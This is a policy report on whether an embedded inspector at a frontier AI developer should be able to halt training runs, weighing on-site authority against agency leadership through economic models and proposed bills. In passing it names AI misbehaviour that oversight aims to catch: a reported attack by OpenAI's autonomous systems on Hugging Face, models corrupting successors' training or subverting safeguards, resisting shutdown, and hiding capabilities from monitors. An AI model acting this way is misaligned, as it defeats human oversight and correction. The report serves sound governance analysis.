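# Should an inspector stationed at an AI developer be able to halt a training run?

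## What halting a training run means, and what inspectors can do today

An embedded inspector is a technical examiner with a standing place and access inside a company that builds AI models. The inspector may work for a government or for an outside evaluator, an organisation that tests models it did not build. In the autumn of 2026 outside evaluators took up such places at Anthropic and OpenAI, both American frontier developers. Frontier developers train the most capable general AI models, and laws usually define them by computing power and revenue. Mines, factories and banks have had inspectors for much longer, and each of those industries has had to settle whether an inspector who sees something dangerous may stop the work or may only report it to someone who can. For AI, the work is a training run, and the power to stop it would rest with agency leadership, meaning the politically appointed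 head of a department or agency, or a named senior official acting for that person.

No country appears to have given an AI inspector the power to halt a training run, so the evidence on who should have that power is indirect. It comes from bills that would create such powers, one cabinet-level suspension of released models in June 2026, and inspectors in other industries.

### Runs, checkpoints and pauses

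A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months on a large cluster of chips, that produces or further trains an AI model. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, its weights, and training gives those numbers their values. At each step the chips feed the model a batch of examples, measure how far its outputs fall short, work out for every weight which small change would reduce the shortfall, and make all the changes at once. Write w(t) for the weights after step t, g(t) for the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η for a small number that sets the size of the step. The simplest version of the rule is then

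w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

and a run applies it over and over. In the first long stage the examples are mostly text and the model learns to predict what comes next. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing and running a program, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. An inspector would have reason to watch the later stage more closely. A model that is only predicting text does nothing outside the cluster. A model in reinforcement learning is already acting, and if its practice environment has a route to the internet, then so does the model.

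A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training, from which the run can resume. To restart cleanly, the developer needs to save the model's weights, the running averages that the update rule relies on, the step count, and the run's position in its data. Developers already save checkpoints because parts of a large cluster often fail, and each failure would otherwise send the run back to the beginning. Halting a run therefore does little technical damage. If the engineers save a checkpoint and then stop, they lose almost no training. If somebody cuts the power, they lose the steps since the last save, so a developer that saves once an hour loses at most an hour's computation. In reinforcement learning, the model may also have to restart tasks it was halfway through. A pause hurts the developer mainly by leaving chips idle and delaying the run.

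In this report, a stop order is a binding instruction to suspend all or part of a training run, with penalties for disobeying it. A partial order might halt only the practice tasks that give the model network access. Either kind of order pauses training without fixing whatever was wrong with the model, so somebody then has to decide whether to resume, return to an earlier checkpoint and train differently, or cancel the run. A cancelled run can in principle restart as long as its checkpoints survive, but if the developer deletes them, the computation used to produce them is lost.

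Pausing a training run is easy to confuse with blocking a release or switching off a deployed model. Blocking a release keeps a model from the public, but the developer can continue training it and its staff can keep using it. Switching off a deployed model takes it away from customers who already have it. The June 2026 suspension switched off a deployed model, which limits what we can infer from it about pausing training runs.

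Every checkpoint saved during a training run is a working model, and the developer can use copies of it inside the company while training continues or is paused. A stop order that covers only the training run leaves those copies running.

Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers need access well before a model is released. Until recently, they often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Some of the worst dangers may come much earlier, during internal use, for instance if a model tries to corrupt the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot assess from the model alone. Apollo's main example is the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging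 Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Apollo's account, the attack arose much earlier in development than any final test. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its argument about timing seems sound. However, the argument supports early access more directly than it supports a power to halt training, and some of the dangers Apollo lists come from internal copies of the model, which halting a run would not affect.

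### Who is inside the developers in December 2026

The present arrangements go back to 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that outside evaluators on the premises were to make the slowdown verifiable. According to Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, Amodei offered them desks, access badges, a view of the company's training and safety procedures, and the right to publish their key findings without Anthropic's editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" the same month. Amodei's essay, as quoted by Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, describes the job as verifying that the company keeps to its safety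 practices, reporting incidents, and helping to assess whether models and the processes that train them are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intend. Amodei named bank supervisors as the precedent, but the job as described includes no power to give orders.

**METR at Anthropic.** METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* also reports. A Ukrainian account, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes the terms in more detail. METR has roughly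 the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and the company encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. No evidence has emerged that METR can halt a training run.

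There is already one example of what such access yields. On 5 November METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, included about fifteen staff interviews, and was not paid for by Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders got METR's conclusions without most of the means to check them. METR could freely share its top-level conclusions about risk and tell readers about the redactions. But for this assessment Anthropic could remove any non-public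 information, a much broader right than the narrow categories in the October announcement. The difference may have arisen because the work started two months before that announcement.

Gyges objects to the whole arrangement because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The piece appeared in September, before the terms were public, and its further claim that METR cannot be a meaningful check looks too strong now that METR has published a report with the redactions marked. But the objection about authority stands, because METR is there only by Anthropic's agreement, whereas a bank supervisor has authority under a statute.

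Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October the company was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe models during training, follow the decisions that govern how Anthropic builds and deploys them, and report incidents. The company adds that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. Under that division of responsibility, the company decides whether to stop a training run.

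**Four assessors at OpenAI.** On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assessment, they may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible, according to the passages that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces. Each has its own assignment:

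- Apollo has six people inside the company for four months. They are to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the plan, which follows models through training, testing and internal use.
- Goodfire, which specialises in reading a model's internal workings, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.
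- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, sampling checkpoints and going through the monitoring records.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults.

OpenAI can ask assessors to redact confidential material and to delay publication. Apollo's terms rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. They also bar Apollo from publishing what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

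How much the assessors can see is in dispute. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

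Transluce has also published its conditions, which give the clearest picture of what an assessor can do about a concern. It may request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee receives the full, unredacted findings. But the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a model still in training is normally one of these. Transluce's listed terms include no right to halt anything, and none of the headings in OpenAI's protocol, which run from scoping and dispute resolution to publication, concerns stopping a run.

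**Auditors promised to the White House.** Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the date came out of a meeting with the administration's AI task force. That date sets a deadline for an accord the companies had signed in September. By then, each company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The list of deadlines does not specify what an auditor may see, publish or stop. The auditors need not be new people, since OpenAI says its four assessors fulfil its commitments under the accord, a reading that Mowshowitz finds plausible.

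### Mine inspectors, workplace inspectors and two ways to be wrong

American law lets mine inspectors halt dangerous work on their own authority, but workplace safety inspectors need a court to do it. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine orders the operator to get people out of the affected area and keep them out until the danger has passed. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before it can be removed. The order takes effect immediately, and the operator can challenge it afterwards before an independent review commission. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger warns the employer and the workers, and recommends that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court for an injunction. Only the court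 can force an unwilling employer to remove the danger. A mine differs from a computing cluster in ways that may matter, including how readily an inspector can recognise the danger.

Whoever holds the power to halt a training run can make a false stop, which is an order to halt a run that was not dangerous, or a missed stop, which is a failure to halt one that was. An official who needs less evidence before acting will make more false stops and fewer missed ones, and only better information reduces both at once. After a false stop, the checkpoint remains, so other experts can examine it and judge whether the alarm had any basis, although a clean result would not prove that later training would have been safe. A missed stop, however, may go unnoticed until the harm occurs.

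The law could assign the power to halt a training run in three ways. It could follow the model used in mines and let the on-site inspector issue a stop order that binds immediately and is reviewed afterwards. It could reserve the order for agency leadership, so that the inspector reports and recommends, and a senior official answerable to elected politicians decides. Or it could split the power by letting the inspector order a short hold, which lapses after hours or days unless a more senior official or a court confirms it. Only that official or court could order a longer stop.

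## The case for letting the inspector on site give the order

On this view, an inspector who finds a training run in a dangerous state can order the company's engineers to save a checkpoint and stop, and the company must comply before contesting the order. Four reasons support this. The inspector knows more about the run than anyone else in government, and reports lose detail each time they move up. Waiting for approval delays the stop until it may no longer help. Agency heads face commercial and political pressure to let the run continue. And a developer that knows the inspector can quickly stop a run will fix problems before anyone has to order it. Few people have proposed this for AI, so much of the case has to come from economic theory and from industries such as mining, where inspectors can already order work to stop.

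### Who has proposed it for AI

The plainest proposal is Dalrymple's *Compute Thresholds* (2023), a short list of rules under which state or international inspectors would oversee every training run above a certain size. The inspectors must have no past or present conflict of interest with the developer. They would test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points during training, using a fixed share of the run's computing budget. They could pause the run at any time if they had evidence that the model was becoming dangerous relative to the developer's precautions, so the same model might justify a pause at a company with weak security but not at one with strong security. The developer could then appeal for permission to continue. Dalrymple does not say whether one inspector could act alone or the whole team would have to agree, and writes that most of the standards for judging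 a developer's precautions did not yet exist.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, would let inspectors stop some training runs from starting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that measure a run's size. That limit is slightly below the size of some leading models of 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both at the facility, and either could refuse. If monitoring during training turned up worrying capabilities or behaviour, the treaty's central agency could order a pause, but the inspectors could not. The inspectors would therefore have most power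 before the run begins. At that stage they could check the training code against a list of permitted techniques, but Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict what the model will be able to do.

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work alongside employees, whom they could question, and would have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing. Choussat and Khoja compare this to having the view of a company's head of security without the powers of the people who run the systems. They expect inspectors to enforce limits on training, and even to disallow certain kinds of training task, but they set out no procedure for halting a run. An inspector with read-only access could still have the power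 to order a halt, because the company's staff would carry out the order.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills makes the fullest argument for giving supervisors wide discretion. He proposes a law that would forbid developers to train models above a set amount of computation unless they accepted government supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff, and would use their own judgement in responding to what they found. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a deployment, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Losing the licence would presumably make it illegal to continue a run, but Wills does not propose letting a single supervisor halt training.

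Wills takes the idea from banking. Tarullo (2026) notes that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make the banks, and supervisors have long used considerable discretion in deciding which practices to curtail. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, adds that supervisors often use their power effectively even when few people oversee them. This is some reason to trust a supervisory agency with discretion, though Wills does not go as far as trusting a single examiner with it.

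Other plans place the power above the inspector. ControlAI, a campaign group, would have a regulator license training runs above 10^25 operations. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the government go to court to halt development if its other safeguards failed. Of these proposals, only Dalrymple's lets inspectors halt a run in progress, and it gives no reason to prefer them to an agency head.

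### What gets lost on the way up

An inspector who has spent months inside a developer knows what the logs normally look like, which engineers to ask, and which earlier alarms turned out to be false. A memo to an agency head contains only a conclusion and a few facts. Economists have studied when a superior who knows less than a subordinate should let the subordinate decide.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared a superior who delegates a decision with one who keeps it and relies on what the subordinate reports. The subordinate is better informed, and the two want somewhat different things. Dessein found that delegating is better for the superior as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the superior's uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher describe the trade-off as one between losing information by relying on reports and losing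 control by delegating.

An invented example shows what happens to the inspector's information. Suppose the right response to events in a run lies somewhere between 0 (carry on) and 1 (cancel the run), and the agency head considers every value equally likely. Only the inspector can see the right value. The inspector is more cautious than the head and always wants a response 0.1 higher than the head does. Each measures the harm from a wrong response as the square of its distance from the one they wanted.

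If the head delegates, the response is always 0.1 too high, and the head's loss is 0.01. If the head asks for a report instead, the inspector has a reason to exaggerate, so the head can't trust exact figures. The most informative report the head can believe has only two grades, below 0.3 and above 0.3. The head then picks the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65, and the average loss is about 0.031, roughly three times the loss from delegating. Delegation is better until the inspector's bias reaches about 0.29. Beyond that, the head does better to ignore the inspector and choose 0.5.

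The result is weaker when the only choice is to halt or carry on. An agency head who trusts the inspector enough to delegate that choice would follow the inspector's recommendation anyway, so both arrangements lead to the same decision. Detail lost in reporting matters when there are more options, such as halting only the practice tasks with network access or returning to an earlier checkpoint. The lost detail also matters less if other people can check the report. The model concerns claims that the superior cannot check, whereas colleagues at the agency could rerun an inspector's test on the same checkpoint. They would find it harder to check a judgement that the engineers' explanation did not make sense.

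Dessein also finds that a superior who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, except when the conflict of interest is extreme. A rule that the agency head must approve every stop is such a veto, so this result favours letting the inspector give the order alone.

### Whether the inspector looks hard enough

In Dessein's model the subordinate already has the facts, but an inspector has to find them. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) models a setting where finding the facts takes effort. The paper distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who has the right to decide but knows little will tend to approve whatever the subordinate recommends, so the subordinate then has the real authority.

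In the model, the agency head learns the facts independently with probability E, and the inspector learns them with probability e. Each of them either learns everything or learns nothing. The head's preferred course of action is worth B to the head. The inspector's preferred course is worth α·B to the head, where α is at most 1 and is higher the more closely their aims agree. Leaving out the cost of effort, the head can expect

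if the head decides: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

if the inspector decides: e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B

The head gains E·e·(1 − α)·B by keeping the decision. For any fixed amount of effort this gain is never negative, so in this model the inspector's superior knowledge alone does not justify delegating. Delegating can be justified because it makes the inspector work harder. Findings are worth more to the inspector when nobody can overrule them, so e rises when the inspector has the final say.

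The inspector's chance of learning the facts may need to rise only slightly for delegation to be worthwhile. Suppose, purely for illustration, that E = 0.2, e = 0.6 and α = 0.8. The head then expects 0.584·B from keeping the decision and 0.560·B from delegating it. If delegation raises the inspector's chance from 60% to 64%, the two options are equal, and any larger rise makes delegating better for the head.

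If the head almost never learns anything independently, E is close to zero and so is the difference between the two arrangements, because the head approves what the inspector recommends. This result depends on the model's assumption that an uninformed head would rather accept the inspector's proposal than do nothing. An official who does not understand the evidence, and who will take the blame for halting an expensive run, may well prefer to do nothing, and then it matters a great deal who holds the formal power.

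Other parts of the model count against the inspector. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to delegate decisions that matter relatively little to them, and halting a frontier training run would matter a lot to any government. However, they also expect delegation when the matter is too new for the superior to have experience with it, which fits AI. Delegation can also make subordinates lazier in their model, if they have an option that is comfortable for them, bad for the superior, and available without any investigation. For an inspector who fears blame, halting the run at every alarm might be such an option. Aghion and Tirole's remedy is to rule out the bad option in advance, which a law could do by requiring specific written evidence for each order.

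Both models also assume that the subordinate answers to the superior. The outside evaluators now working at AI developers do not answer to an agency head, so the economic argument fits a government inspector much better than it fits them.

### Waiting for approval

An inspector who could order a halt would not have to spend time writing a report to persuade a senior official and then waiting for an answer. According to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), bank examinations occupy teams of up to a dozen people and can take six to twelve weeks, with a lot of drafting and redrafting. Delegation would save only part of that time, because much of it goes on collecting evidence, which an inspector with the power to halt a run would also need to do.

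If the agency head must approve a stop order, training also continues until the head replies. An official who is travelling, or wants another briefing, has in effect decided to let the run go on. If the inspector can give the order, the run stays paused while the official decides. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework for model releases that has the same defect as the approval rule. Under that framework, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) must evaluate each new model before release but cannot block it. If CAISI misses a deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

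Aghion and Tirole also found that the more urgent a decision is, the less the superior investigates before approving it. In the extreme case the superior approves without checking, so approval only adds delay. If the head instead refuses to sign anything unchecked, urgent stops will not happen. Prior approval is useful in an emergency only if the head can check quickly or knows something important that the inspector does not.

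### Pressure on agency heads

A political appointee who halts a run at a large American company has to defend the decision to the company, its investors and the White House. One objection will be that a rival is catching up. Choussat and Khoja report the common argument that the United States has to race because it could not be sure China was slowing down too. An agency head would probably hear this about every proposed stop, even when the fault was local.

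Appointees can also lose their jobs quickly. According to *What Should Be Done*, an essay on American AI policy, the administration hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI, and senior officials fired that person within a few days. Whatever the reason, an official who can be fired that quickly has little protection when making an unpopular decision. An inspector with civil service protection and a statutory duty would be harder to remove, and could answer a complaint by pointing to the evidence the law requires.

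This is the least certain of the four arguments, because it shows that agency heads have reasons to hold back but not that inspectors have fewer. The June 2026 suspension shows that political leaders will sometimes act against a developer, though one case can't show how often they decline to. Inspectors also face pressure, since they work every day among the people whose run they would be halting. Wills warns that supervisors can become too deferential to an industry, particularly one that pays much better than government.

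### A power the developer can see

Suppose a developer knows about a fault in its monitoring. Fixing the fault would cost F, and a stop order would cost C. If the developer cares only about cost and thinks an unfixed fault will lead to a stop with probability p, it will fix the fault when F is less than p·C.

Requiring a second official to agree lowers the chance that an unrepaired fault will lead to a stop. Suppose the inspector would act on the fault half the time, and the agency head would approve 40% of the inspector's recommendations. The developer then faces a 50% chance of a stop if the inspector can act alone and a 20% chance if the head must agree. If a stop would cost $10 million, the developer would spend up to $5 million on the repair when the inspector can act alone, but only up to $2 million when the head must agree. These figures are invented, and there is no direct evidence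 about how large the effect would be. Still, it seems right that developers would spend more on repairs if the inspector could act alone, provided they believe the inspector would use the power.

But a developer can also lower p by hiding the fault. Wills expects discretion to encourage openness, because companies learn that being forthcoming brings lighter oversight. Aghion and Tirole give a reason to expect the opposite. In their model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the superior's withholds information that the superior could use to overrule them. A company may do the same with its inspector. An engineer who talks freely to METR today might be more guarded with an inspector who could halt the run the same day. Deterrence therefore works best if the inspector can see the logs without asking for them, as in Choussat and Khoja's proposal.

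### Order first, review afterwards

Review can come after the inspector's order, as it does in American mines. This answers the usual first objection, that nobody could review an order that takes effect on one person's word. The inspector would put the order in writing, name the run or the part of it that must stop, and set out the evidence. The developer would pause the run and could then appeal to a person or body that had no part in the order and could confirm, narrow or lift it. The reviewer would have the same logs and model as the inspector.

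If the inspector needs prior approval to halt a training run, the run continues while the reviewer decides, whereas later review lets the inspector stop it first. Both procedures can have the same reviewer and require the same evidence.

Aghion and Tirole call a version of this contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without permission, and the superior may reverse the decision later. Reversal involves some loss, so the superior steps in only when the mistake is serious. The subordinate has more reason to investigate than under prior approval but less than under full delegation, and the superior's control also falls between the two. Reversing a stop order should lose little, since the run can resume from its checkpoint. A reviewer could therefore correct even moderate mistakes, although an inspector who expected frequent reversals would have less reason to investigate.

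People who would give emergency powers to senior officials also accept that those officials can act first and have their decisions reviewed afterward. ARI would let the government intervene against an imminent threat that existing standards do not cover, subject to prompt judicial review. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the head of the central agency could change the limits on training immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the member governments' council approved it.

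A successful appeal cannot recover the days the chips sat idle, so the developer would still bear much of the loss if the review was slow. Review after the fact also addresses only some of the dangers Wills sees in discretion. It can correct an arbitrary or overzealous order, but an inspector who has grown too close to the company gives no order, so there is nothing to appeal. To catch those cases, the agency would have to make inspectors record the alarms they decided not to act on, and have someone else read the record.

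## The case for leaving the order to the head of an agency

On this view, the inspector finds the danger and reports it, and a department head or a named senior official decides whether the company must stop. Most of the legal drafting so far follows this approach. Two House bills and ARI's blueprint would each give a senior official an emergency power over frontier models. Their sponsors have mostly argued for federal oversight in general, so part of the case for leaving the decision to a senior official has to be inferred from how the proposals work.

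### Why someone senior should decide

An official who oversees every developer can treat them alike. Suppose the inspector at one company halts any run that seems to carry more than a 5% chance of serious harm, while the inspector at a rival waits for 20%. If both companies have runs at 12%, only the first must stop. It falls behind a competitor whose run is just as dangerous, and the public is still exposed to that run. Companies also want to know in advance what will get a run stopped. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

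But an agency head can be consistent only about the cases that inspectors report. Suppose each of the two inspectors keeps their own threshold when deciding what to report, and the head would halt any run above 10%. The head then stops the first run and never hears about the second. To avoid this, the agency would need common criteria for reporting, and it could just as well give inspectors common criteria for halting runs themselves.

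A senior official can also see more of the national consequences. In its June 2026 blueprint for federal AI law, OpenAI points out that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in cyber, chemical and biological defence that no company can match (reproduced with commentary in Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). If a model in training turns out to be good at designing pathogens, the danger depends partly on who is trying to steal it and what they can already do. An inspector at the company may know neither. Khan cautions that using such intelligence in model evaluations would require clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not yet exist in usable form. The Secretary may be cleared to read the intelligence, but the specialists who understand the model would need clearance too. And in some emergencies, such as when a model has broken out of its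 practice environment and is attacking another company's servers, the inspector already knows enough to want it stopped without a national view.

Another argument for leaving the order to an agency head is that it would produce a written record. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified, and wants elected and appointed officials to enforce published rules instead. The complaint is fair, but the people blocking those releases are senior officials, so seniority alone evidently does not produce a record. A statute has to require one, and it could require one from an inspector as well.

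The argument from accountability is harder to answer. OpenAI's blueprint holds that representative government, rather than any single lab, company or interest group, should decide the pace of AI development. The Senate confirms cabinet secretaries, the President can dismiss them, and congressional committees can demand that they explain their decisions in public. Voters have no comparable control over a technical examiner with civil service protection. If halting a run could affect national security or the economy, it seems reasonable to leave the decision to someone who can lose their job over it.

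### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the most detailed version of this power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". "Development" includes training runs. The inclusion of internal use matters almost as much, because an order could then cover copies of a checkpoint that staff are still using while the run is paused. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by continuing from a copy. The Secretary could restrict only part of the work, or allow it to continue once particular safeguards were in place.

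The bill may not cover the start of a training run. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a new model reaches that total only partway through training. ARI's blueprint uses the same figure but explicitly includes models whose training is intended to reach it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". That wording applies to the risk and not the harm, so a run that was producing a dangerous model might qualify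 well before anyone could misuse it. A court might read "imminent" more strictly.

The bill would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess whether their safety measures are adequate. If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond, so a run could continue for days or weeks after the referral. The Secretary can also act without a referral, which is an advantage over relying on inspectors alone, because the Secretary can still order a stop if an assessor misses a danger or keeps quiet about it.

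The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger is too imminent to allow this. The order takes effect when the company receives it. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but does not need that official's agreement. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, it must apply them before making a full finding, but the Secretary can issue a provisional order before then.

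The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days of the request. The department must hand over all the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the company applies on day 10, the Secretary has until day 40 to decide. The provisional order expires on day 45, which leaves five days to issue a final order. If the company applies on the first day, it could have a decision by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse a week later unless a final order replaced it. If the Secretary has not decided by day 45, the provisional order expires and the Secretary cannot issue a final one. The Secretary also cannot issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

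The **final order** requires a full written finding and lasts up to 90 days, so the first two orders together could halt a run for up to 135 days. The Secretary can renew the final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding each time based on the current facts. The Secretary must lift an order once the company meets the conditions stated in it or the danger has passed, and must answer a company's request to lift an order within 14 days.

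Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse without issuing a final order, section 8 appears to rule out ordinary court review. A company could therefore lose 45 days of training to a provisional order that only the department had reviewed. After a final order, the company can go to the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn the order if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Training stays suspended in the meantime unless the court decides otherwise. Anyone who favors leaving the order to the agency's head because courts can hold the agency to account should want earlier review.

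The bill would make a mistaken order to stop training much more visible than a mistaken decision not to issue one. Congress would learn of every order within three days, and the department would have to publish final orders, with redactions. Section 8 has no similar requirement for when the Secretary receives a referral and decides not to act. State attorneys general who opt in would apparently receive the referrals too, so officials outside the department could know about an ignored warning, but they could not issue the order themselves.

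Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million a day. A person who wilfully disobeys could also face a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and original cosponsor of the bill, confirms this reading. If an official tried to stop a run on that ground by any other route, as a government inspector would have to, the order would be unenforceable and the developer could sue to have it set aside. The same would apply to a cabinet-level action like the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models, if it rested on that ground. Courts could not read the power into another law unless that law expressly referred to section 8.

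This clause does more to exclude the inspector than the grant of power to the Secretary does, because Congress could let both of them halt runs. The best reason not to is probably that a company could satisfy the Secretary's conditions and then face a second order, with different conditions, from another part of the government. That is a good reason to stop other departments from issuing long orders. But the clause also forbids an inspector from pausing a run for an afternoon while the Secretary considers the evidence, and the risk of conflicting orders is a weaker reason for that.

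### Shorter orders and later triggers

ARI's blueprint, published in August 2026, would also let senior officials halt development, internal use or public release. The statute would name the offices that hold this power, and the officials would take technical advice before using it. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force during a quick court review, but would lapse if the court had not ruled within a fixed period. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

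In ARI's version, the government has to start defending its order in court within three days, whereas under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act the company may wait more than a month for an ordinary hearing before a judge. ARI's short limit would make a mistaken or politically motivated order easier to end. It would also leave the government little time to gather evidence about a model that few outsiders understand, and an agency that feared losing in court might not issue the order. Government examiners inside the companies could help by collecting evidence before the 72 hours began, since ARI would require them to report at once any imminent severe risk that existing rules do not address.

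ARI also tries to make emergency orders rare. It would require each developer's safety framework to state in advance the conditions for stopping development. For example, ARI suggests that a developer halt whenever people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, until someone resolves the dispute. An inspector could then point to a condition the company had already accepted instead of issuing an order.

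The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives a comparable power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. But the Secretary can act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of incident requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Three other kinds can occur before anyone is hurt: interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down, concealment by the model of what it is doing or can do from a monitoring system, and a loss of control, meaning the model is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. None of these three counts if it happens during structured testing.

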